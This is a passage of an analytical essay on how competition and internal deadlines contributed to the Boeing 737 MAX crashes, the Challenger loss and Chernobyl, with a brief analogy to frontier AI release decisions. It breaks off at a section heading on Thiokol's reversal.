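# Rival competitors and internal deadlines as sources of pressure in engineering disasters

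## What is the difference between racing a rival and racing a deadline?

Schedule pressure is any push to act by a certain time, whether it comes from a rival, a plan or nature. Investigators found it in the background of three engineering disasters: the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station. Its sources differed. Boeing was competing with Airbus to sell airliners. NASA, the US space agency, had political targets to meet and launch customers to keep. The staff at Chernobyl worked under a state production plan and had no competitor.

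Managers can postpone a deadline they set themselves but cannot delay a competitor, so pressure from a rival should in theory be harder to resist. It is unclear how much this difference matters, because people also cling stubbornly to their own deadlines, sometimes at great risk.

### The three disasters

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered it more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157. According to the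 House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo led Boeing to make extensive efforts to cut costs, keep the programme on schedule and avoid slowing the production line.

Challenger lifted off on 28 January 1986 after a freezing night in Florida. Ground controllers lost its signal 73 seconds later, and all seven crew members died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right solid rocket motor, where the O-ring seals failed to hold back hot gas. NASA was hurrying the whole launch programme. It flew nine missions in 1985, scheduled 15 for 1986 and projected 24 a year by 1990.

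In the early hours of 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a turbine that was spinning down could keep the pumps of reactor Unit 4 running. A power surge destroyed the reactor. The cause of the surge remains uncertain, but the emergency shutdown probably made it much worse, because the control rods at first added to the reaction as they entered the core. Two workers died at once, and 28 of the 134 emergency responders with acute radiation syndrome died within four months, according to Germany's radiation protection office, the BfS. The WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) projected up to about 4,000 eventual deaths among the 600,000 or so most exposed people. Time pressure is harder to identify here than in the other two cases. The unit had entered service in December 1983 without this test, and when the operators could not reach the planned power level that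 night, they changed the procedure on the spot and continued.

Schedule pressure is at most part of the cause in each case. Every one of these machines had a serious technical fault, and an organisation under no time pressure can also build a bad control rod. Pressure might explain why nobody fixed the fault, or why nobody stopped when there were warning signs.

The investigations also differ in kind. Democratic staff of the House Committee wrote the Boeing report after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The Presidential Commission took sworn testimony from everyone who played a key role in the Challenger launch. The Chernobyl account revises an earlier one. In 1986 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), accepted a Soviet explanation that blamed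 the operators almost entirely. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) presents the group's revised view, which shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design and the system of regulation but still held that the operators had acted badly. None of these investigators set out to compare a rival with a deadline, so any comparison has to rely on findings they made for other purposes.

### Rivals, internal deadlines and dates set by nature

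A rival is an outside organisation that gains customers, contracts, prestige or a lead if another organisation waits. Airbus is Boeing's rival because an airline that tires of waiting for one company's jet can order the other's. Many outsiders can put pressure on an organisation without being its rivals. The controller of the Kiev power grid was not competing with the Chernobyl plant, but disrupted its timetable on the afternoon before the explosion by asking it to postpone its test. The operators did not resume lowering the reactor's power until after eleven that night.

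An internal deadline is a date that the organisation, or an authority above it, sets and could move. It can be a project manager's milestone or a ministry's production target. NASA's planned flight rate is a clear example, because NASA did move it. The agency planned early on for a launch every week, then lowered the rate several times, to 24 a year. The Presidential Commission judged even the reduced rate overambitious. The two crew training simulators could support no more than 12 to 15 flights a year.

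Nobody can move a date set by nature. NASA planned to send two spacecraft, Galileo and Ulysses, towards Jupiter in May 1986. If it missed May and early June, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. People facing such a date can still choose to accept a worse result, as NASA did on Challenger's last mission. The shuttle was carrying a satellite to observe Halley's Comet, and planners had moved the launch to the afternoon to give it the best light. The change ruled out a back-up emergency landing site at Casablanca, which could not handle a landing at night. Late in January, when the best viewing conditions were out of reach anyway, planners moved the launch back to the morning and regained Casablanca.

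The shuttle programme faced all three pressures at once in the winter of 1985–86. It had commitments to satellite customers, a flight rate to build up and a launch window for Jupiter to meet. The Jupiter missions depended on Centaur, a booster rocket with volatile propellants carried in the shuttle's cargo bay. Safety reviewers still had unresolved questions about it a few months before the planned flights. Engineers were planning added protection for a military version, but in the rush to make the 1986 window NASA did not approve those improvements for the first two boosters. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million to add them. The commission never learned whether the safety reviewers would have let Centaur fly without them.

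The two pressures can be hard to separate because people often experience competition as a deadline. Boeing kept to its schedule for the 737 MAX partly because of competition from Airbus, although the schedule was formally an internal deadline that Boeing could have changed. If a competitor would have gained from a delay, the deadline is at least partly a result of rivalry.

Pressure can also build without a direct order. After the Challenger accident, rumours spread that someone outside NASA had pressured the launch team. The Presidential Commission found no evidence of this and concluded that NASA officials had made the decision alone. It also found that the programme was struggling to keep crew training, spare parts and staffing in step with the flight rate. These findings are compatible, because a schedule can put an organisation under strain for years without any outsider intervening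 in a particular launch.

### When is a pressure harder to resist?

"Harder to resist" is too loose a phrase to test as it stands. People who gave way to a pressure have every reason to describe it afterwards as irresistible, and outsiders have every reason to doubt them. Four narrower questions do better, since records, experiments and interviews can bear on each of them:

1. How large is the cost of waiting?
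2. Who has the power to remove that cost?
3. Does the cost vanish if everyone waits?
4. Is a person who asks for delay heard?

What a decision-maker loses by delaying varies enormously, even inside one agency. NASA managers put off Challenger's launch because of forecast bad weather on 26 January and again because of crosswinds on the 27th. Each delay lost them about a day, whereas missing the Jupiter window would have lost them a year. An aircraft maker that delays mainly loses orders, and a single order can be huge. In November 2011 Lion Air signed for 230 Boeing 737s, 201 of them the MAX, in a deal worth $22 billion. The loss from delay does not include passengers' lives or the damage Boeing did to itself by hurrying, such as a worldwide grounding that had already lasted 18 months when the committee's staff finished their report. The damage from hurrying is a reason to wait, but the decision-maker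 can only guess at it beforehand, whereas a lost order is easy to picture.

People under pressure from an internal deadline may have no power to change it. NASA's leaders could have cut the flight rate, but an engineer at one of their contractors could not. The night shift at Chernobyl had no say over the production plan, though somebody in the Soviet state did. When the pressure comes from a rival, nobody inside the company can remove it, but a body with authority over both competitors might, by holding them to the same checks. Much then depends on whether that body is strong enough to use its authority. The IAEA's advisory group thought pressure to meet production goals was inevitable, so safety needed an independent regulator with real powers of enforcement. It found that the Soviet Union had no such regulator. In the United States, the House Committee documented cases in which FAA managers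 overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

When everyone waits, the only losses that disappear are those that would have been a rival's gain. If Boeing and Airbus had each spent an extra year on safety checks, neither would have taken orders from the other by being first. They would still have paid their engineers for another year, and airlines would have spent another year flying less fuel-efficient aircraft. If every power station in the Soviet Union had paused for extra tests, the electricity shortage would have been worse than if one plant had paused alone. The launch window for Jupiter would have closed on schedule however many space agencies agreed to wait. Most real delays involve both kinds of loss, so it is necessary to establish in each case how much of the loss was somebody else's gain.

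On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the solid rocket motors, were alarmed by the cold forecast. The company advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the expected temperature at launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's management then reversed the advice, although its engineers continued to object. Stanley Reinartz, a NASA project manager, decided not to take the matter to the level above him. The officials who approved the launch therefore didn't know about the original advice or the continuing opposition, and the Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. On the same day as Thiokol's warning, these officials had called off a launch because crosswinds at the runway exceeded the allowable speed. NASA was therefore able to delay when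 conditions exceeded a set limit, but it did not delay over a disputed argument about cold seals.

Warnings also failed to bring adequate changes in the other two cases. In 2016 a Boeing employee with authority to act on the FAA's behalf raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. The employee did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. The control-rod fault at Chernobyl had come to light in 1983 at Ignalina, a Lithuanian plant with the same type of reactor. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and said that design changes would follow, but made none. Requests for delay may fail in much the same way whether an organisation is racing a rival or a deadline. If so, the source of the pressure would matter less than this comparison implies.

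The later sections consider these four questions for each case. Three disasters cannot settle them, partly because they do not include organisations that felt the same pressure, waited and had no accident. Commissions of inquiry do not investigate those organisations. Experiments, field studies and a wider set of accidents have to supply some of the missing evidence.

### The same choice in artificial intelligence

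Companies that build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, now face a decision of this kind. Alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, can fall behind the growth in the models' capabilities. The company must then decide whether to hold back its next model until alignment work catches up, while its rivals may continue. It also sets its own release dates, so an engineer who hears that a launch cannot slip may not know whether the reason is a competitor or the company's own schedule.

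## How did Airbus's new aircraft change what Boeing built?

At the start of 2011 Boeing was planning to replace the 737 with an entirely new aircraft, which it had been studying since 2005 under the name Project Yellowstone. The 737 had carried passengers since 1968, and the version then in production, the 737 Next Generation (NG), was the third generation. By the end of August Boeing had instead committed to a fourth generation of the 737. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure traced this reversal to pressure from Airbus. Its evidence shows how that pressure, beginning with a phone call between two chief executives, affected particular pieces of equipment.

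### The call from American Airlines

Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010. It was the existing A320 with new engines, which promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. On 14 January 2011, James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told staff that Airbus would find the job harder than it expected and that customers struggled to see the sense in a re-engined aircraft. He did not think Boeing would re-engine the 737, and thought the right answer was probably a new small aircraft towards the end of the decade.

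American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade. That spring its chief executive, Gerard Arpey, called Jim McNerney, the chief executive of Boeing, to tell him that American was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus and that Boeing would have to offer something similar soon if it wanted to keep the business. The committee's staff relied on the New York Times for their account of the call. On 20 July American ordered 260 jets from the A320 family, 130 of them neos. It also promised to take 100 current 737s from Boeing and 100 of a re-engined model that Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. On 30 August Boeing launched that model as the 737 MAX, with commitments from five airlines for 496 aircraft.

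Re-engining the 737 was also cheaper than building a new aircraft, but the threat from American better explains why Boeing changed its mind in the summer of 2011. Re-engining was presumably already the cheaper option that January, when Albaugh was arguing against it. Richard Aboulafia, an analyst at the consultancy Teal Group, estimated in 2011 that an all-new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. Boeing could not ignore the difference, because it was losing tens of millions of dollars on each 787, its new long-haul jet. By January 2015 those production losses had passed $26 billion.

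Re-engining was also quicker. Albaugh's new aircraft would have appeared towards 2020, whereas the MAX carried its first paying passengers in May 2017. In 2011, Boeing could see unusually clearly what it stood to lose by waiting. It knew the customer, American Airlines, and roughly how many aircraft were at stake. The competing offer was almost ready to sign, and Boeing could not postpone American's decision.

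The choice also left the MAX without a central alerting system, which helps pilots decide what to deal with first when several things go wrong at once. New airliner designs have commonly included one since 1982, and the 737 was the only Boeing airliner without it. Boeing argued that fitting one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted an exception. The committee's staff thought such a system might have reduced the confusion on both flights that crashed.

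### Clocks, test hours and a promise about training

Few of the engineers who designed the MAX had any dealings with Airbus, and they experienced the competition mainly through targets. Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, wanted countdown clocks in the conference room where senior managers held their reviews. The clocks showed the time left until "power on", when workers would first switch on the aircraft's electrical power in the factory, and until the first flight. Leverkuhn told the committee's staff that the clocks were an "excitement generator". He also said that "the value of a day" was one of the programme's mantras, and that people had to be thorough but had a schedule to meet. After the first flight, in January 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to that schedule.

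A countdown clock is weak evidence of danger. Careful projects have them too, and Leverkuhn may well have meant his to raise morale. Cuts to testing are more worrying. In 2012 Boeing removed 2,000 hours from its regression testing of the MAX's electronics. In regression testing, engineers repeat earlier tests to check that a change has not broken something else. Boeing also considered cutting 3,000 hours of support for test flights and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. Boeing's aim was to lower costs, however, and the cuts are not clear evidence that it was short of time.

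Boeing's target with the widest effects was to let anyone qualified on the 737 NG fly the MAX without training in a simulator. Pilots would instead take a course that they could complete on a computer, which regulators call Level B training. Boeing aimed to keep it to 16 hours or less, and the FAA eventually estimated that the approved course would take about two. This appealed strongly to airlines because simulator sessions cost money and there were few simulators. Even in January 2020 there were only 34 full-motion MAX simulators in the world, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 737 pilots.

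In December 2011, Boeing tied money to the target in a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer for the MAX. If Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably, Boeing would pay the airline $1 million for every MAX it delivered. Boeing would also pay for any required training beyond ten hours. Counting Southwest's later orders and options, the penalty could have reached nearly $400 million.

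In July 2014 Boeing announced in a press release that NG pilots would not need a simulator course to fly the MAX. The FAA did not make its provisional decision until August 2016, and Boeing's staff knew that a stricter ruling would break a public promise. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737, warned managers in February 2015 that a requirement for more than Level B training would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers, because they would not have enough simulators. Three months later an official in the FAA's Seattle office listed six systems on the MAX, not including MCAS, that might require simulator training. The official also complained that Boeing had argued for three years that it could not meet the latest certification rules because of their effect on training. The FAA later accepted Boeing's answers on all six systems.

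Leverkuhn and Teal both told the committee's staff that the training target was about safety. Leverkuhn said a pilot who flies an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX on to Detroit should not have to keep remembering which aircraft it is. That is a reasonable argument for making the two aircraft handle alike, but a much weaker one against extra practice. In 2017 Forkner talked an airline out of requiring simulator training for its own MAX pilots. He later boasted in a message to a colleague about how much money such efforts had saved Boeing.

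### Why did MCAS rely on one sensor?

The MAX needed MCAS because its engines were larger than the NG's. The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. If the nose rises too far relative to the oncoming air, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. When a sensor indicated that the nose was rising too far, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down.

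The aircraft had such a sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one reading, so it could not distinguish a broken sensor from a real emergency. Comparing the two readings would have allowed the software to detect a disagreement and leave the controls alone. If the false reading continued, MCAS could push the nose down again after the pilots had raised it.

Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise a malfunction and correct it. Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and the rules did not require it to. In December 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design did not change.

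In March 2016 Leverkuhn and Teal approved a more powerful version of MCAS, which could move the stabiliser further at low speeds. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA for permission to delete MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA.

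The training target had some influence on how Boeing described MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees noted that if they emphasised that MCAS was a new function, the FAA might ask for more certification work and more training. They planned to describe it as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim. This helps explain why pilots and regulators knew so little about MCAS. The evidence that competition led to the single sensor is less direct. The committee's staff blamed the lack of a back-up on Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would cope, and a manufacturer with no competitor could have made the same mistake.

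### The airspeed system Boeing left out

The link between the training target and a missing safety feature is easier to document for synthetic airspeed. An airliner normally measures its speed by comparing the pressure of the air entering small tubes on its nose with the pressure of the surrounding atmosphere. If part of this equipment fails, the pilots may no longer know how fast they are flying. A synthetic airspeed system estimates their speed from the aircraft's GPS ground speed, the last known wind, its heading, its pitch, and the angle at which it meets the air (the angle of attack). Because the calculation uses the angle-of-attack sensors, it can also help reveal a fault in one of them. Boeing had already built such a system into the 787.

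In February 2013 a Boeing technical pilot wrote in an email that adding synthetic airspeed to the MAX would drastically change the emergency checklist that pilots had to know by heart. The pilot said that making it standard equipment would probably endanger the programme's instruction to keep training at Level B.

Some engineers kept pressing for it. In March 2014 an internal Boeing document recommended adding the system to both the NG and the MAX at the next suitable software update. The addition was one of eight proposed changes intended to prevent pilots from losing control of Boeing aircraft. Accidents of this kind had killed 1,493 people on board between 2002 and 2011. According to the document, the 737 was the only Boeing model on which pilots could not replace false air data on their displays with correct data.

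One engineer later filed an internal complaint, which the Seattle Times and the New York Times reported. According to the complaint, managers rejected the idea three times because of its cost and possible effect on training, and Teal made the final decision. Leverkuhn said he had not heard of the proposal until the newspapers reported it, and that the programme sometimes rejected changes because of schedule or cost, or because the aircraft did not need them. The engineer also told a Senate committee that a manager had said in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." The only source for that remark is the engineer's memory, but the objection about training appears in Boeing's own emails.

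Synthetic airspeed probably would not have prevented the crashes. The House Committee suggested only that it might have given the Lion Air crew another clue that a sensor had failed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew correctly diagnosed the problem without it but still could not save the aircraft.

More time might not have saved the engineers' proposal for synthetic airspeed. Even if Boeing had given itself another year, the system would still have conflicted with its sales strategy by threatening the promise about simulators and the contract with Southwest.

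### Pressure on the inspectors and on the factory

In November 2016, during the busiest period of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its employees who act on the FAA's behalf about undue pressure. More than 520 people took part. Of those who answered, 39% said they had experienced it, most of them more than once. About 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents described problems including heavy workloads, schedule pressure, and confusion about representing the FAA while also serving as Boeing's technical experts. When members of Congress asked about the survey in 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97% of the respondents understood how to report undue pressure.

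Muilenburg's answer missed the point, but the survey covered Boeing's representatives in general, so it cannot show how much of the pressure came from the MAX, let alone from Airbus. A similar survey from a quieter year would have made the 39% much easier to interpret.

Once the FAA had certified the MAX, the main pressure moved to the factory at Renton, near Seattle. Boeing had thousands of orders to fill, so it raised production from 42 aircraft a month to 47 in 2017 and 52 in 2018, and planned to reach 57 in 2019. Suppliers could not always keep up, so workers had to leave aircraft unfinished until the parts arrived, often doing jobs out of their normal order.

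On 9 June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Renton and a retired naval officer, wrote to Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme. At the time, 38 unfinished aircraft stood outside the factory. Pierson warned that workers were exhausted and that some were bypassing established procedures, deliberately or unknowingly. He said he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft, and he recommended stopping the line until the workers had caught up.

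Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first and that managers were trying to give people time off. Arranging a meeting took more than five weeks. Pierson later testified that when he told Campbell the armed forces would halt an operation that showed such signs of trouble, Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

Production continued to rise, and Pierson retired early in August. The Seattle Times reported that by the first week of September the plant was about 31,000 jobs behind schedule. Some work groups had asked for a pause, but managers told them it was impossible because of the effect on suppliers, airline customers and the share price. Competition from Airbus was not among these reasons, although airlines tired of waiting could have turned to it. By then Boeing was trying to meet its own monthly targets, which its success against Airbus had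 made possible.

Boeing probably built both of the crashed aircraft shortly after Pierson's warning, but the committee's staff found no evidence that the production problems he identified contributed to either accident. His story does show how Boeing treated a request to stop production. Muilenburg testified that the company had added quality checks in response to Pierson's concerns but had not reduced the production rate. Boeing did not reduce the rate until April 2019, after the second crash.

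### How much of this was the race with Airbus?

Democrats wrote the House report, so its conclusions call for some caution, but party politics probably did not distort it much. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes that Rick Larsen, the Democrat who chaired the aviation subcommittee, represented a district with Boeing factories and thousands of Boeing employees. He had good reason to protect the company. At a hearing in December 2019, a Republican, Mark Meadows, joined a Democrat in demanding that the FAA investigate Pierson's concerns. The most damaging evidence also comes from Boeing's own emails, contracts and presentations. Muilenburg told Congress that competitive pressure never took priority over safety at Boeing, but the airspeed emails are hard to reconcile with that.

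Boeing was competing on both time and operating costs. It launched the MAX partly under time pressure, since it needed an aircraft to offer before American gave all its business to Airbus. The training target mainly concerned operating costs. If Boeing and Airbus had both waited a year, Southwest would still have wanted a jet that its pilots could fly without simulator sessions. A regulator could have removed the temptation to avoid these sessions by requiring them from the start, whatever the schedule.

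William Lazonick, an economist at the University of Massachusetts, puts more of the blame on payments to shareholders. Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $17.4 billion on dividends and $43.1 billion on buying back its shares. Lazonick argues that this may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. The total is more than eight times the estimated extra cost of a new aircraft over a re-engined one, so Boeing very likely had the money to be careful.

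Several current and former employees told the committee's staff that the priorities had changed much earlier, after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas to be Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had meant to run Boeing like a business rather than a great engineering firm. If the employees are right, Boeing's priorities had been shifting for years before Airbus launched the neo.

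The shareholder explanation fits the reduced testing and the rejection of synthetic airspeed rather well, but it is less convincing for the launch decision. Even if Boeing had spent more on an all-new aircraft in 2011, the aircraft probably would not have been available soon enough for American. The two explanations are also compatible, because a company anxious about its share price has more to fear from losing a famous customer and more reason to save money while trying to keep that customer.

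The 787 raises another doubt about blaming the neo, because Boeing developed the 787, an all-new design, before the A320neo existed. In January 2013 regulators around the world grounded the 787 after its lithium-ion batteries caught fire in two incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, found that Boeing had made faulty safety assumptions and that the FAA had overseen the company inadequately. Boeing employees acting for the FAA had also missed critical deficiencies. The committee's staff found much the same failings in the MAX.

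Boeing also had a rival when it developed the 787, because Airbus sold long-haul jets too. But the 787 case does suggest that the weaknesses in certification were older than the contest over the neo. Airbus's new aircraft explains well why Boeing built the MAX when it did, but only partly explains why the MAX was unsafe.

### What the crashes cost Boeing

By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the two crashes at nearly $19 billion. The credit-rating agency Moody's had estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. At that rate, the 387 delivered before the grounding would have earned it $4.6 billion to $5.8 billion, less than a third of what the crashes cost. Boeing's customers were losing money too, with Southwest reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded MAXs.

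In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots before the aircraft returned to service, giving up the selling point that had shaped so much of the design. It also stopped production that month, with about 400 undelivered jets already in storage.

Meanwhile, Airbus could keep delivering the A320neo. Boeing's total MAX deliveries still stood at 387 in June 2020, 15 months after the grounding began. MAX orders had fallen from a peak of more than 5,000 in 2018 to 4,559, a drop of about 9%. Airbus may not have gained all of that business, because by then the pandemic had left many airlines with little need for new aircraft.

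A 9% loss was modest for an aircraft that had crashed twice and could not fly. But most of these airlines had already signed contracts and arranged their fleets around the MAX, whereas in the spring of 2011 American had signed nothing with Boeing for a re-engined 737 and was free to buy from Airbus. The modest loss therefore doesn't necessarily show that Boeing had exaggerated the danger of keeping customers waiting.

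## Did a rival push NASA to launch Challenger?

In the winter of 1985–86, NASA had a rival in Arianespace, the mainly French company that sold launches on Europe's Ariane rocket. Arianespace was winning satellite customers who would once have had to fly with the Americans. But no witness mentioned Ariane in the testimony about the launch decision quoted by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The witnesses talked about the weather, the O-rings, NASA's launch rules and, in the case of the engineers at Morton Thiokol, pressure from their customer, NASA. Competition with Ariane somewhat influenced how often NASA tried to fly, though probably less than NASA's own promises did.

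### A target older than the competition

From the start, NASA advertised the shuttle as a way to make spaceflight "routine and economical". On 4 July 1982, as the last test flight ended, President Reagan made it the country's main launcher for military and civilian government missions. Much of the shuttle's cost was fixed, so flying more often lowered the cost of each flight. In its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the House Committee on Science and Technology found that NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year mainly to reduce the cost per flight, and also to show that access to space had become routine.

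NASA's forecasts of demand for the shuttle were highest before it had a competitor. In 1979 it forecast demand for 44 shuttle-loads in 1985, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s* (1986). The United States was then the only country launching satellites for Western customers, and remained so until 1983. NASA lowered the forecast to 39 in 1980, 22 in 1983 and 14 in early 1985. Actual demand in 1985 was a little over 12 shuttle-loads, including satellites launched on ordinary rockets.

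Even the lower rate was too much for the staff and equipment. The shuttle's managers lost $83.3 million of the $285.3 million they needed for spare parts, and technicians took 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready. Many contract workers at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida worked at least 72 hours a week. On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned lift-off.

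The pace also affected what NASA knew about the O-rings. It held Challenger's formal readiness review on 15 January, while the previous mission was still in orbit. When that shuttle's boosters came back, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring in one of the joints. The finding reached the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, too late for the formal review but in time for a meeting the day before the launch. This directly links the flight rate to the part that failed, but the timing may not have made much difference, because Marshall already knew about erosion on earlier flights and had kept flying.

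### What could NASA lose to Ariane?

The United States helped create its own competitor when it hesitated in 1971 to launch Symphonie, a European communications satellite that threatened an international system Washington had agreed to support. Europe responded by developing Ariane. American planners mostly discounted foreign rockets because they expected the shuttle to be much cheaper. In 1984 Ariane launched a satellite for GTE, an American telecommunications company. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Price wars reach celestial heights*, this was the first American spacecraft carried by a foreign rocket, and Arianespace had orders to launch 28 satellites.

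In 1985, 21 communications satellites were due for launch, 12 on the shuttle and nine on Ariane, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cloudy future overshadows shuttle success*. The commercial business was worth about $500 million a year, and NASA and Arianespace shared it roughly equally until both had accidents in 1986, according to the same newspaper's *West faces costly gap in satellite launch schedule*. Reliability mattered as well as price. NZPA's *A set-back for commercialising space* reported that NASA had launched only five of the ten missions it planned for 1984, and that business executives were already complaining about the shuttle's cost and unpredictable schedule before the Challenger accident.

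NASA competed mainly by keeping its prices low. Hanushek (1985), the deputy director of the Congressional Budget Office, set out the figures for a House subcommittee in March of that year, in 1982 dollars. NASA's original price for a full shuttle was $38 million. It charged $71 million for flights from 1986 to 1988 and proposed $87 million for the three years after that. Whether $87 million would cover the cost of operating the shuttle depended on how often it flew:

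| Flights in 1989 | Average operating cost per flight | Average full cost per flight, including development |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $126 million | $258 million |
| 18 | $98 million | $186 million |
| 24 | $84 million | $150 million |

At 24 flights a year, NASA could cover its operating costs by charging $87 million per flight. At 12 flights a year, that price would leave it almost $40 million short on each flight, and raising the price enough to cover the gap might send customers to Arianespace. Competition therefore gave NASA another reason to want a high flight rate. NASA also had a reason to fill any spare capacity, since one more flight would add only about $42 million to its costs.

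The White House was worried about the competition too. Its *Shuttle Pricing* (January 1985) referred to an official assessment of whether the shuttle and private American rockets could remain competitive internationally. The White House's *Shuttle Pricing for Foreign and Commercial Users* (July 1985) set out Reagan's decision that NASA would auction shuttle space from the 1989 financial year, with a minimum bid of $74 million for a full load. This was $13 million less than NASA had proposed, and less than the average operating cost even at 24 flights a year. In December, Congress declared in *42 USC 2466*, part of the U.S. Code, that the shuttle "should serve commercial users".

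However, the business at stake was small compared with NASA's target. The White House reserved only three shuttle-loads a year for commercial and foreign customers, although NASA could offer them any space still unsold two years before a launch. The *Outside Users Payload Model* (1985), a detailed forecast the research organisation Battelle made for NASA, included a more cautious version in which the shuttle and Ariane would divide 279 payloads between 1985 and 2000, with about 179 going to the shuttle. Only 100 of the 279 were open to competition, and 87 of those were communications satellites. Those 100 would have filled about 31 shuttle flights, or roughly two a year.

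Battelle may have underestimated the competition, because it assumed that another 40 American communications satellites would almost certainly fly on the shuttle, although GTE had already shown that American companies would use Ariane. But adding those 40 still leaves fewer than three flights a year open to competition, and Battelle's more optimistic forecast had about four. Hanushek expected the shuttle to fly at least 12 to 15 times a year whatever NASA charged commercial and foreign customers, which was about as many flights as NASA's simulators could support. NASA could have lost many satellites to Ariane without running out of work for the shuttle.

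### Customers who asked NASA to wait

Satellite owners often disrupted the schedule by asking for a later launch. NASA usually agreed and never charged the penalties it was entitled to. When the owner of a Westar communications satellite asked to move from December 1985 to March 1986, NASA had to change the cargo on four flights. As a result, Challenger's January mission lost its slot for a commercial satellite and was assigned the satellite that was to observe Halley's Comet.

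NASA also put paying customers first when its own equipment failed. After one shuttle's main engine shut down on the launch pad, the agency moved a commercial cargo to the next flight, displacing some of its own cargo. Harold Draughon, who managed mission planning at the Johnson Space Center, told the commission that NASA "did not have to" do this and that it made the next three or four flights late.

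A competitor makes such requests harder to refuse, because an unhappy customer can go elsewhere. But NASA was also accommodating when no customer was threatening to leave. It added Bill Nelson, a congressman from Florida, late to the mission before Challenger's. Gregory Jarvis, an engineer from the satellite manufacturer Hughes, had to give up his seat and moved to Challenger, where he died. Leonard Nicholson, another manager at Johnson, said his staff had complained about late changes to missions but that the political advantages outweighed their objections. The commission also blamed NASA's "can-do" attitude, which had helped it reach the moon but made it reluctant to turn down an exciting job.

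### The night before the launch

Challenger's main cargo on 27 January was a relay satellite for NASA's own communications, and it carried no commercial satellite. No satellite owner would have left NASA because this launch was a day late. Boeing, by contrast, knew in 2011 which airline it would lose by waiting.

That afternoon, engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah told Marshall they were worried about the cold and thought the launch should wait until at least noon the next day. At the teleconference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented their firmer recommendation not to launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

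Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. His question about whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April became famous. Mulloy told the commission that people had taken it out of context, but accepted that he might have used some of those words. He said he had meant that a 53°F limit might prevent NASA from launching until April.

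This helps explain why a short delay seemed so serious. Waiting for a warmer day might have delayed the launch by a few days at most, but a permanent rule against launching below 53°F could have kept NASA from flying for much of the winter, in a year when it planned 15 missions. Mulloy was thinking about the rule, and he was right that it would have disrupted the schedule. But he could have postponed one launch while the engineers argued about the rule.

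A long delay would also have endangered the missions to Jupiter, because Challenger was due to fly again in May, during their launch window. One of the two spacecraft, Ulysses, belonged to the European Space Agency, which had developed Ariane, so Europe was NASA's customer as well as its competitor. Nobody mentioned Jupiter in the testimony the commission quoted about the teleconference, and a day's delay in January would hardly have affected a launch in May. The launch window had a clearer effect on the Centaur booster, for which NASA had already granted several exceptions to its safety requirements and was considering more.

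### Why did Thiokol change its mind?

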